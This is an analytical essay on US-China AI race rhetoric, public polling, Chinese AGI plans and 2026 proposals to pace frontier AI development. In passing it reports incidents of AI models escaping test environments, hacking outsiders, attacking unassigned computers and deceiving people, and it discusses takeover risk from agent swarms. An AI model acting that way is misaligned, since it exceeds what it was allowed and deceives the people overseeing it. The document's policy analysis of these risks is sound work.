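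The best part of the argument is that Starr did this during a real arms race with the Soviet Union. If the United States could set strict limits for nuclear plants during the Cold War, competition with China is a poor excuse for having none for AI.

Khlaaf and Myers West call the replacement of these standards "safety revisionism". A safety case is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. AI companies have applied the term to claims such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying what counts as one or how unlikely it has to be. Testing a chatbot on general puzzles also reveals little about whether it can safely help choose targets in a war. The Pentagon set up a task force to work out how to evaluate such models, then followed it with a unit for "rapid" experimentation.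 Khlaaf and Myers West think this leaves the armed forces with unreliable systems that enemies can tamper with, and that hurrying to beat China therefore makes the United States weaker.

In the same speech as his remark about hand-wringing over safety, Vance called for "reliable power plants", and power plants are reliable because of safety engineering. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that he could mock safety and praise reliability together because the AI field had redefined "safety" as speculation about what models might want.

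The accusation against AI safety organizations is weaker. Khlaaf and Myers West show that people have used the race to argue for adopting AI quickly, but not that warnings about extinction made any official accept more risk. One of their examples of the race argument is an article by Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, who had just published a long case against racing to superintelligence. Khlaaf and Myers West also called loss of control speculative in April 2025, which is harder to defend after the incidents of 2026.

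The AI companies would exceed Starr's limit by more if the extinction warnings are right. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover in the next year is 10%, roughly the figure Christiano gave in the 2026 interview with Patel, and only one takeover in ten would kill everyone. Each person's risk of death would then be 1%, or 100 times Starr's limit.

By the decision rule described earlier, the more someone dreads China winning the race, the higher the chance of catastrophe they can accept. Pete Hegseth used the same reasoning when he said that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". He didn't say how imperfect the alignment could be, and no American law requires him to.

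### What the China argument does to voters

Surveys suggest that most Americans want to lead in AI but also want safety rules, so officials can't simply say that voters demanded a race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership at least 6 out of 10, but RAND did not ask what they would give up for it. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that when a polling firm asked 2,702 registered voters to choose in April, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

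Support for particular rules is even broader. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 78% of 1,007 likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards, while 8% preferred no regulation. Only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI. The institute campaigns for caution, and "no regulation" is a weak alternative, but 77% of Republicans also chose the standards. More Republicans than Democrats supported export controls (72% to 61%).

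To find out what an argument does to people, researchers have to show it to some of them and not to others. The closest test of "beat China" against "protect humanity" dates from 2018. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a research group then based at Oxford told 2,000 Americans that an AI arms race with China was beginning and divided them at random into four groups. One group read nothing more. The others each read a short news article:

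- The nationalist article said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a National Security Council official.
- The arms race article said that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The "common humanity" article gave the same warning about war, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then said how much they agreed with two statements, one in favour of investing more in military AI and one in favour of working with China to avoid an arms race.

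The nationalist and common humanity articles had little effect. Only the arms race article changed much, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. Many people also saw no conflict between the two policies. GovAI's *Appendix C* reports a correlation of −0.05 between the answers, so a person's view of one statement barely predicted their view of the other.

This is a little encouraging for people who want restraint, because a plain warning about the race did better than an appeal to beat China. But GovAI had already told all four groups that a race was under way, so the nationalist article may have added little. The "humanity" article was about war between countries, not AI escaping control. Few Americans had thought much about either in 2018.

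A poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, found a much larger effect. At first, 19% of Americans wanted policies that let companies develop AI rapidly, and 66% wanted limits. After the pollsters asked them to consider China becoming the world leader, 33% wanted rapid development and 50% wanted limits. The poll had no comparison group, and respondents had just answered several questions about the Chinese Communist Party, so they could have guessed what the pollster was interested in. Even so, the China argument probably weakens support for limits, though it didn't produce a majority for rapid development in this poll.

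Warnings about extinction do badly with the public for other reasons. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Of the six themes, jobs did best, children came second and existential risk came last. None of the messages was about China. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants, which fits the advocates' hunch that conservatives are more receptive to security arguments.

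A real incident may work better than either kind of message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, where people turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. The first script relied on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. The second replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked outsiders and deceived people. Listeners who had dismissed such dangers as far-fetched now took them seriously, and many were horrified. But the groups were small, they were not part of a randomized experiment, and the script had changed in other ways too. Some of the conservative men worried that American rules would not bind China, and most of those men wanted a binding international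 agreement.

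## Whether China is racing, and how the argument sounds in Beijing

American rules will not bind Chinese companies, as the men in the focus groups saw. How much that matters depends on what China would do while Americans were being careful. If the Chinese government is trying to build superintelligence first, it could use the time to get ahead. If it mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals, the United States can be more cautious than advocates of racing suppose.

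China competes with the United States in AI. It wants export markets, better weapons and less dependence on American technology. But a country can want all of these without trying to be first to superintelligence, and people who argue for racing usually assume that China is trying to be first.

### What Chinese leaders have asked for

China's clearest official statements of ambition, such as its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, are fairly old. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that at a study session on 31 October 2018, Xi Jinping ordered China to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies".

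The newer plans are mostly about using AI. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its main goals are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems by spreading AI through existing industries, as the Internet+ programme of 2015 sought to do with the internet. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI, but says only that China will "explore development paths" for it.

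The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which may suggest software that is useful in many industries rather than a machine that overtakes humanity. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A government that sees AI this way will want it used widely, but has no special reason to fear being a few months behind.

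A government that secretly wanted superintelligence might publish the same plans, but Chinese plans also tell provinces, banks and state companies what to do, so leaving out a major goal would make that goal harder to reach. The government's handling of computing power is better evidence. Transformer found no concerted move to centralize it, though the state-led AGI project Americans imagine would require one. Rendall and colleagues add that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are not yet visible in AI.

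### What the laboratories want and can afford

The people who would build a Chinese AGI are more ambitious than the planners. The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, have said they want to pursue it. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

Their budgets are much smaller than their American rivals'. Transformer puts Zhipu's total fundraising, including its stock market listing, at around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. That comparison is a little unfair, because Zhipu is a start-up and Alibaba can spend far more. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement that it would invest 1 trillion yuan, or roughly $140 billion. Even if the bank spent all of it in one year, that would be less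 than a fifth of what the five largest American cloud companies were on course to spend in 2026.

Low spending is ambiguous evidence, though, because American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less money. They may therefore be spending modestly on AGI because they can't spend more. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks these constraints and government policy have both pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency, adoption and robotics.

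Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that bigger language models are the way to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, argue that AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. If they are right, some of China's work on robots is AGI research, and outsiders who count only data centres will underestimate how much AGI research China is doing.

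The Chinese military is interested in AI too. In its 2019 defence white paper, China predicted that "intelligent" warfare would arrive soon, and any large army would like better drones and faster targeting. These military uses give the government a strong reason to keep up in AI but much less reason to want a superintelligence, since commanders need weapons that obey them. Reuters reported, in an article also cited in *The three main doctrines*, that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. This shows that officials regard these people's knowledge as sensitive, but it would be sensitive for commercial reasons as well.

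Public evidence suggests that some Chinese companies want AGI, and that the government wants to lead in AI generally but has not organized the country to reach superintelligence first. In mid-2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly wrote that the United States and China were not yet in a race to AGI, although the rhetoric was moving in that direction.

### How far behind China is

By late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cites two recent estimates. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the overall performance gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7%, and reported that they had traded places at the top of various rankings since early 2025. JPMorgan analysts still judged the United States to be ahead in capability, but wrote that two Chinese models released that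 summer, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came close to the American frontier and were much cheaper to run.

Qi was writing for the Global Times, a state-run newspaper that tends to portray China as catching up, but neither estimate comes from a Chinese source. The 2.7% figure is easy to misread, because two models that can both answer nearly every question in a test will have close scores even if one is much better at work the test doesn't cover. These comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released.

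Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, may partly explain why the gap stays small. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distill models such as Claude and GPT. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless but defended distillation as a normal practice that American companies also use.

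Distillation helps a company follow closely but is little help in getting ahead, because the company needs a better model to learn from. If Chinese developers rely on it heavily, an American slowdown would slow them down too, at least until they drew level. This is one of the better reasons to think that the United States would lose less ground in a short pause than the size of the gap suggests.

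China could build a dangerous AI system even if it isn't trying to win the race. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published an argument in January 2026 that Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely if American ones achieved superintelligence, and that the United States might be no more able to keep a monopoly than it was with the atomic bomb. A Chinese system could also escape human control, so a safety plan has to include China.

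### The "dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has made the best-known case that the race is largely an American story. He calls it a "dangerous fiction" that the US and China are racing towards a decisive strategic advantage. In a passage that *The three main doctrines* quotes, he writes that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win", and that almost nobody outside the West promotes the stronger versions of the story. He thinks there is a real race to AGI, but that it is mostly between American companies.

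Ó hÉigeartaigh also thinks many people who tell the story benefit from it, through investments or looser regulation. Rendall and colleagues compare this with earlier cases in which groups exaggerated foreign threats when they had inside information and something to gain. They accept that some people promoting the story probably believe it.

It is fair to call the claim that Beijing is running a national project to reach superintelligence and then dominate the world "fiction", but the word is too strong for the looser claim that China wants to lead in AI, which Chinese leaders have made themselves since 2017. In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) takes the opposite view, describing two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Some of this disagreement is about words, because two countries can compete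 recklessly in AI even if neither government is aiming for superintelligence.

The evidence for the fiction thesis also comes from fewer independent sources than it seems to. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues also rely on his work. But several China specialists who had no part in that paper told Transformer much the same thing. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals in the next five years. Graham Webster of Stanford said most Chinese discussion of AI lacks the "epic, messianic narrative" common in the United States.

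One reply is that intentions can change. A frightening demonstration of AI might push Chinese leaders into a crash programme, as the bombing of Hiroshima pushed Stalin into one. China already has capable laboratories and a government with the power to merge them. Aschenbrenner made this argument in 2024, when he wrote about what China would do once it took AGI seriously.

This is a good reason not to base American policy on China's current plans alone. It is a weaker reason to race, because an American project that looks close to success is what would most likely prompt China to start racing. A Chinese crash programme would also be hard to start in secret. The government would have to gather scarce chips from companies that are using them, and customers, suppliers and foreign intelligence services might notice. The United States should not count on China needing four years, as Stalin did,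 but it could watch for signs of a crash programme and decide beforehand how to respond.

### How talk of a race can start one

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story dangerous because it could be self-fulfilling. He was worried about this well before ChatGPT. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) considered the risks of race rhetoric separately from the risks of an actual race. Both the rhetoric and a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely.

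Suppose American officials believe that China is racing, and cut off its supply of chips to give American companies time to be careful. The officials see this as defence, but they would do the same if they wanted to dominate China, and prominent Americans have published essays calling for military superiority. A cautious official in Beijing will prepare for the worse possibility. He will pay for domestic chips and guard China's researchers, and he may ask for the AGI project that the Americans feared. The Americans will then see that China really is racing, and conclude that they were right all along. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma.

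In one version of the trust dilemma, a country holds back only if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will too. If a speech about global dominance lowers China's confidence in American restraint from 60% to 40%, China will switch to racing, even though neither country's goals have changed.

Talk of a race also changes who wins arguments within China. Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025, just as the White House released its AI Action Plan. She told Transformer that at one meeting, a Chinese participant pointed to the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" and said it made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails.

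This is one unnamed person's remark at an international conference, where a Chinese speaker might well want to blame Washington. It is plausible, though, because American advocates of restraint also have to spend time proving that they aren't helping the enemy. After Senator Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026, the head of the American Edge Project said that China was running a propaganda campaign against data centres, and that lawmakers who called for more regulation were "walking right into it".

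Falling behind could also make a country desperate. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes lessons from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which people act as governments and AI companies. The organizers became much more worried that a country about to lose would attack before its rival could deploy transformative AI. They also noticed that people playing the Chinese government tended to make alignment a priority, so the games China won were often the ones with the least existential risk. The players were guessing how Chinese leaders would behave, so this is poor evidence about China, but it shows that people who think the problem through don't automatically picture China as the reckless side.

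The self-fulfilling prophecy has been slow to come true. Chinese planners wrote their cautious line about AGI almost two years after "Situational Awareness" and eight months after the Action Plan. The Trump administration's decision to allow H200 sales to China may have slowed it by making talk of a decisive race less believable. Chinese leaders may also not have taken American talk about superintelligence seriously yet. If so, the risk of a spiral will grow as AI becomes more impressive.

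### How Beijing answered Amodei

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, combined a safety argument with a plan to stay ahead of China. It asked AI companies to slow down and Washington to keep advanced chips from China. China's Foreign Ministry replied two days later. In *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, Castillo and Chan (2026) quote the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Guo wanted all parties to work together on AI, but the reply leaves open whether Beijing thinks AI could escape human control.

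Some coverage attributed a harsher reply to the Commerce Ministry. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that the ministry had called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". The ministry was almost certainly responding to the American accusations about distillation instead. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported nearly the same words as the ministry's answer to those accusations on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared.

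The ministry's statement still shows how officials describe American policy in their own words. In the full Chinese text, *商务部：美方AI蒸馏指控是推行科技霸权、搞算力垄断，中方坚决反对* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce accuses Washington of tying the interests of particular companies and investors to national security. It also complains that some American AI companies put broad regional restrictions in their user agreements. It argues that the United States wants to win alone instead of letting humanity win together. American advocates of racing say their victory would benefit everyone, and here the Chinese government claims to speak for humanity while defending its own companies. The statement ends by offering talks and threatening retaliation.

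Chinese security officials present AI as a threat to the nation too. Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) reports that one official published an essay the day after Amodei's. He accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their advantages in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

The most direct criticism of Amodei's argument came from experts interviewed for the Global Times article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). One of them, Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, called the essay contradictory. He said Amodei accepted that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but also wanted to restrict China's chips and widen the American lead. In the report by Castillo and Chan, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society similarly asked,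 if Washington wants China's help with safety while denying it computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Chip controls and an agreement with China can be compatible. The United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still negotiated limits on missiles. But the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited both sides' missile defences, whereas chip controls slow down only China. Amodei needs to offer China something in return, and the Chinese government has little reason to value a promise that American companies will also be careful, because it can't check whether they are.

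Two of the experts questioned Amodei's motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Anthropic faces growing competition from Chinese open-source models and wants to protect its advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who has worked with Amodei, said that once people believe AI will decide the future of civilization, they see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure", which makes it more valuable. Both points are fair, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and limits on distillation would directly help it against cheaper rivals. But Amodei's argument could still be correct even if it benefits Anthropic, and Chinese companies would gain from defeating it.

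A Global Times editorial used the danger of AI to argue for Chinese access to technology, much as some Americans use it to argue for American leadership. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), the editorial dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook" and warned that excluding China from AI innovation would raise the risk of losing control of AI. There is some truth in this, since countries that don't share safety research will repeat one another's mistakes, but including China would not by itself make AI easier to control.

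### Reading Chinese state media

These sources deserve different amounts of weight. A ministry's statement is an official position, so the Commerce Ministry's offer of talks and its threat of countermeasures are both evidence of policy. A Global Times editorial shows what message the authorities are happy for readers at home and abroad to see, but it isn't a commitment. The experts quoted in the paper's reports may be sincere, but its editors chose whom to call and what to print.

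Global Times kept close to the official line that week. Four days after Guo's remarks, its *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) repeated part of his phrase, reporting that the American calls for a slowdown risked "confrontation and vicious competition". Several articles with the same message are therefore not independent signs of what Chinese leaders think.

The coverage does show how little trust an American offer to slow down would get. Qi's experts saw no real difference between Amodei, who wanted to slow down, and the American officials who refused to, because they thought both wanted to contain China. One of the experts, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that "no company will actually slow down". American companies could prove him wrong by slowing down in a way that Chinese inspectors could verify, which would probably do more than another essay to change minds in Beijing.

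State media are least useful for judging whether Xi wants superintelligence, the question that matters most to advocates of racing. The Global Times has reason to boast about how close Chinese models are to American ones and to play down what China might do with a lead, so its articles would look much the same either way. An order to gather the country's best chips in one place would be far better evidence that he wants it.

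## The 2026 attempt to slow down while staying ahead

Advocates of racing had promised for years that whoever was ahead would use some of the lead to be careful. In 2026 American companies were ahead, many of their employees were worried, and several chief executives said it was time to slow down. That makes the year a fairly good test of the promise, though a short one, because the first pauses came only in the summer.

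### The employees' letter

On 28 July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They weren't asking anyone to slow down yet.

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, all from people at companies building advanced models. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. Amodei signed, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, to whom Aschenbrenner had dedicated "Situational Awareness". The letter and much of what followed stemmed from several incidents in which AI systems escaped their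 test environments or attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack.

OpenAI endorsed the letter in careful words that left it free to continue developing AI for the time being. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes the company's statement that "at some point in the future" AI might advance so fast that the world would have to pace it.

Employees asked the government for a way to slow down their own employers because the companies face what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as a prisoner's dilemma. A company that slows down alone loses ground to the others, and competition law may stop the companies from agreeing among themselves to slow down.

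### Amodei's three essays

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, called for the government to regulate advanced AI roughly as it regulates aircraft, but did not yet ask companies to slow down. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block the release of a model that failed.

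The June essay also improved the entente strategy by adding safety rules that coalition members would coordinate. Members would also have to reject using AI for repression. Countries that were "less naturally aligned" could join once they met the standards, and Amodei hoped the whole world would eventually join. But members would still deny chips to adversaries, and his main reason for wanting a lead was still military. He wrote that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. In the same week, according to The Decoder, Anthropic released its most powerful public model so far.

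By September Amodei thought that testing was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei guessed that within 6 to 12 months a misbehaving swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He asked companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work could keep up, which he called pacing. They would go on training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

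1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, because some of these agreements would be legally difficult.
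3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them, while the United States keeps its export controls.

The evaluators are the most useful part of this plan, because a promise to slow down is worth little if outsiders can't check it.

### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Michael Parekh, 2026), a newsletter for technology investors, summarizes the outline's five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Anthropic has already taken some steps of its own.

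| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic has done |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Published a redacted risk report in August |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block both releases and training | Agreed to an outside assessment of its models and safety practices |
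| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Begun working with them |
| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build the next one | Adopted a wait of 14 days |
| Pacing | Thresholds that stop companies from training or deploying models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and paused general releases of new frontier models |

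The power to stop training is the most radical part. Parekh says in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that the testing and pacing rules together would come close to a licence to train. A government agency could forbid a company to build a model at all, even without an immediate danger. In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. He now prefers thresholds, because they let a company continue once it makes its model safer. The agency would still have to decide how safe a model with a given level of ability must be, and researchers don't yet know how to measure that well.

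The speed limit is meant to slow the process by which each model helps build the next. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports a November finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every four months and loses all of that extra speed during each wait. A 14-day wait would then slow its progress by about 6%, and a 60- to 90-day wait by roughly 25% to 37%. The real effect would be smaller, because the company's older models could keep helping.

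The wait would matter much more if AI systems could build their successors in a day. A company could then go through 365 generations in a year with no wait, about 24 with a 14-day wait, and about five with a 75-day wait. So Anthropic's version does very little now, but could do a lot in an intelligence explosion if the company kept to it.

### Can a country slow down and stay ahead?

In the November essay, Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also denies that his "Race to the Top" means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but that denial is about companies, not states. In the process he describes, one company adopts a good practice, recruits and customers reward it, and competitors copy it. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. A company can take part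 without being the fastest, although Amodei admits that the process works better for the leader and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

In the sentence about authoritarian states, Amodei is writing about countries, and he does specify which ones have to finish first. He is therefore not contradicting himself, but he hasn't given up racing, because he wants the democracies to go more slowly and still win.

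That is possible if something slows China down by at least as much. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. But Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety research. If China kept its present pace, one extra year would use up even a 12-month lead, and two would leave the United States a year behind.

Slowing down a little rather than stopping does not avoid the problem. If American companies worked at 70% of their former speed and Chinese companies at full speed, a six-month lead would last 20 months and a 12-month lead would last 40. By the time China caught up, the Americans would have gained 6 or 12 months for safety, the same amount as the lead they had given up.

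Amodei says that coordinated pacing would let the companies keep their commercial advantage and the United States keep its lead. He is probably right about the companies, since none of them falls behind the others if they all slow down together. But an agreement among American companies would slow only the Chinese companies that rely heavily on copying American models. Most of the extra year or two would have to come from chip controls or an agreement with China.

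Amodei's plan includes both chip controls and cooperation with China, but Chinese critics of the September essay pointed out that each makes the other harder. Chip controls alone would work for a few years at most, and Washington had already weakened them. Without strong controls or Chinese cooperation, the United States would lose the lead that Amodei considers essential if it slowed down for long.

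Embedded evaluators could in principle help with an agreement by showing China that American companies were keeping to a limit. But it would be hard to find evaluators whom both governments trust. Someone who worries about Chinese spies stealing a model won't want Chinese inspectors in the building where it is kept, and Chinese officials may not believe an American nonprofit.

### Who supported the plan and who objected

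The day before the September essay, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with competitors. Parekh says that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported Amodei's proposal within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented.

They gave up nothing by agreeing, because nobody had to slow down first. But their answers also fit a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, their honest answer would have been that they wanted everyone else to slow down while they raced on.

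Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company has shaped the rules in its own favour. Anthropic would gain from some of what it has asked for. Willison reports that Anthropic called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation shortly before the employees' letter. Large companies can also afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones.

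Much of the plan fits poorly with regulatory capture, though. The rules would not apply to small companies, and a leader would usually reach a capability threshold first and have to wait while others caught up. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", whereas companies that want protection from regulation usually ask for one national rule that overrides stricter state laws. According to Parekh, Amodei also told lawmakers that obeying the rules should not protect AI companies from lawsuits.

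The British magazine UnHerd published the opposite complaint, that slowing down would be a gift to China. This has some force against a slowdown of a year or more, for the reasons already given, but much less against a delay of a few weeks by one of several leading companies.

Karpf asks the better question of whether the industry should set its own pace at all. He grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic has been telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A company with that much to gain is a poor judge of when it has been careful enough. The November plan would partly address this concern by letting a government agency stop Anthropic's own training runs, but Anthropic sets its own pace until Congress passes such a law.

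Some people who share Amodei's fears have become his harshest critics. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in 2026, some because they thought it had pushed the industry towards AI that improves itself. In November, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and demanded a ban on self-improving AI. These critics think Anthropic helped cause the acceleration it now wants to limit, and Amodei's remark that being ahead speeds up the field supports that view.

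### What the government did

By Parekh's account, Washington dismissed the September warnings as a hoax. But the same month, Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, and his administration took steps to set up a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. Amodei praised these steps in a footnote. A hotline can keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, though it doesn't limit what either country builds. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they agreed to limit missile defences.

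Further cooperation may be some way off, because Trump has reportedly refused to work with China on AI safety. But a government can refuse to accept limits on its own companies and still want to hear about a rival's accidents.

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei says it also recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

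This was still a considerable change for an administration whose vice president had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" 19 months earlier. It restored, in voluntary form, some of the outside checking that safety advocates had lost in 2025. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. But the commitments cover how companies check their models, and companies can do that while improving the models as fast as ever.

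In early December members of Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of them yet law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would demand:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
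- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm outsiders in ways nobody intended. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

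The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's plan, and its liability rule is tougher than anything in his five principles. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Amodei was right in September about how soon a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet, the law would come too late to prevent it. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which improves the chances of a strong bill, but Trump would still have to sign it.

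### Has anyone actually slowed down?

OpenAI was the first to slow down. Altman said in July that a security breach had forced the company to pause training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused training its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. Two days later, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the company was also slowing the release of new models. At the end of November, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused training its most capable models in September.

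Customers would hardly have noticed the pauses, because OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra during the same period. A company can release a model that it finished training earlier, so the launch doesn't mean the pauses were fake. But they may have been a smaller sacrifice than they seem, because a pause in training frees chips that could serve paying customers. In September so many people were using Astra that OpenAI ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription.

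Anthropic's delay was more deliberate. Amodei says no incident prompted it, and *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial". It is very substantial for a company that is rarely more than a few months ahead of its American competitors. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it gave up almost half of its lead.

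The staff changes may be a better sign than the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior people. Moving staff is harder to reverse than a delay, and it puts the extra time to use. The company also says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. This is much better than what happened to OpenAI's earlier pledge of computing power for alignment.

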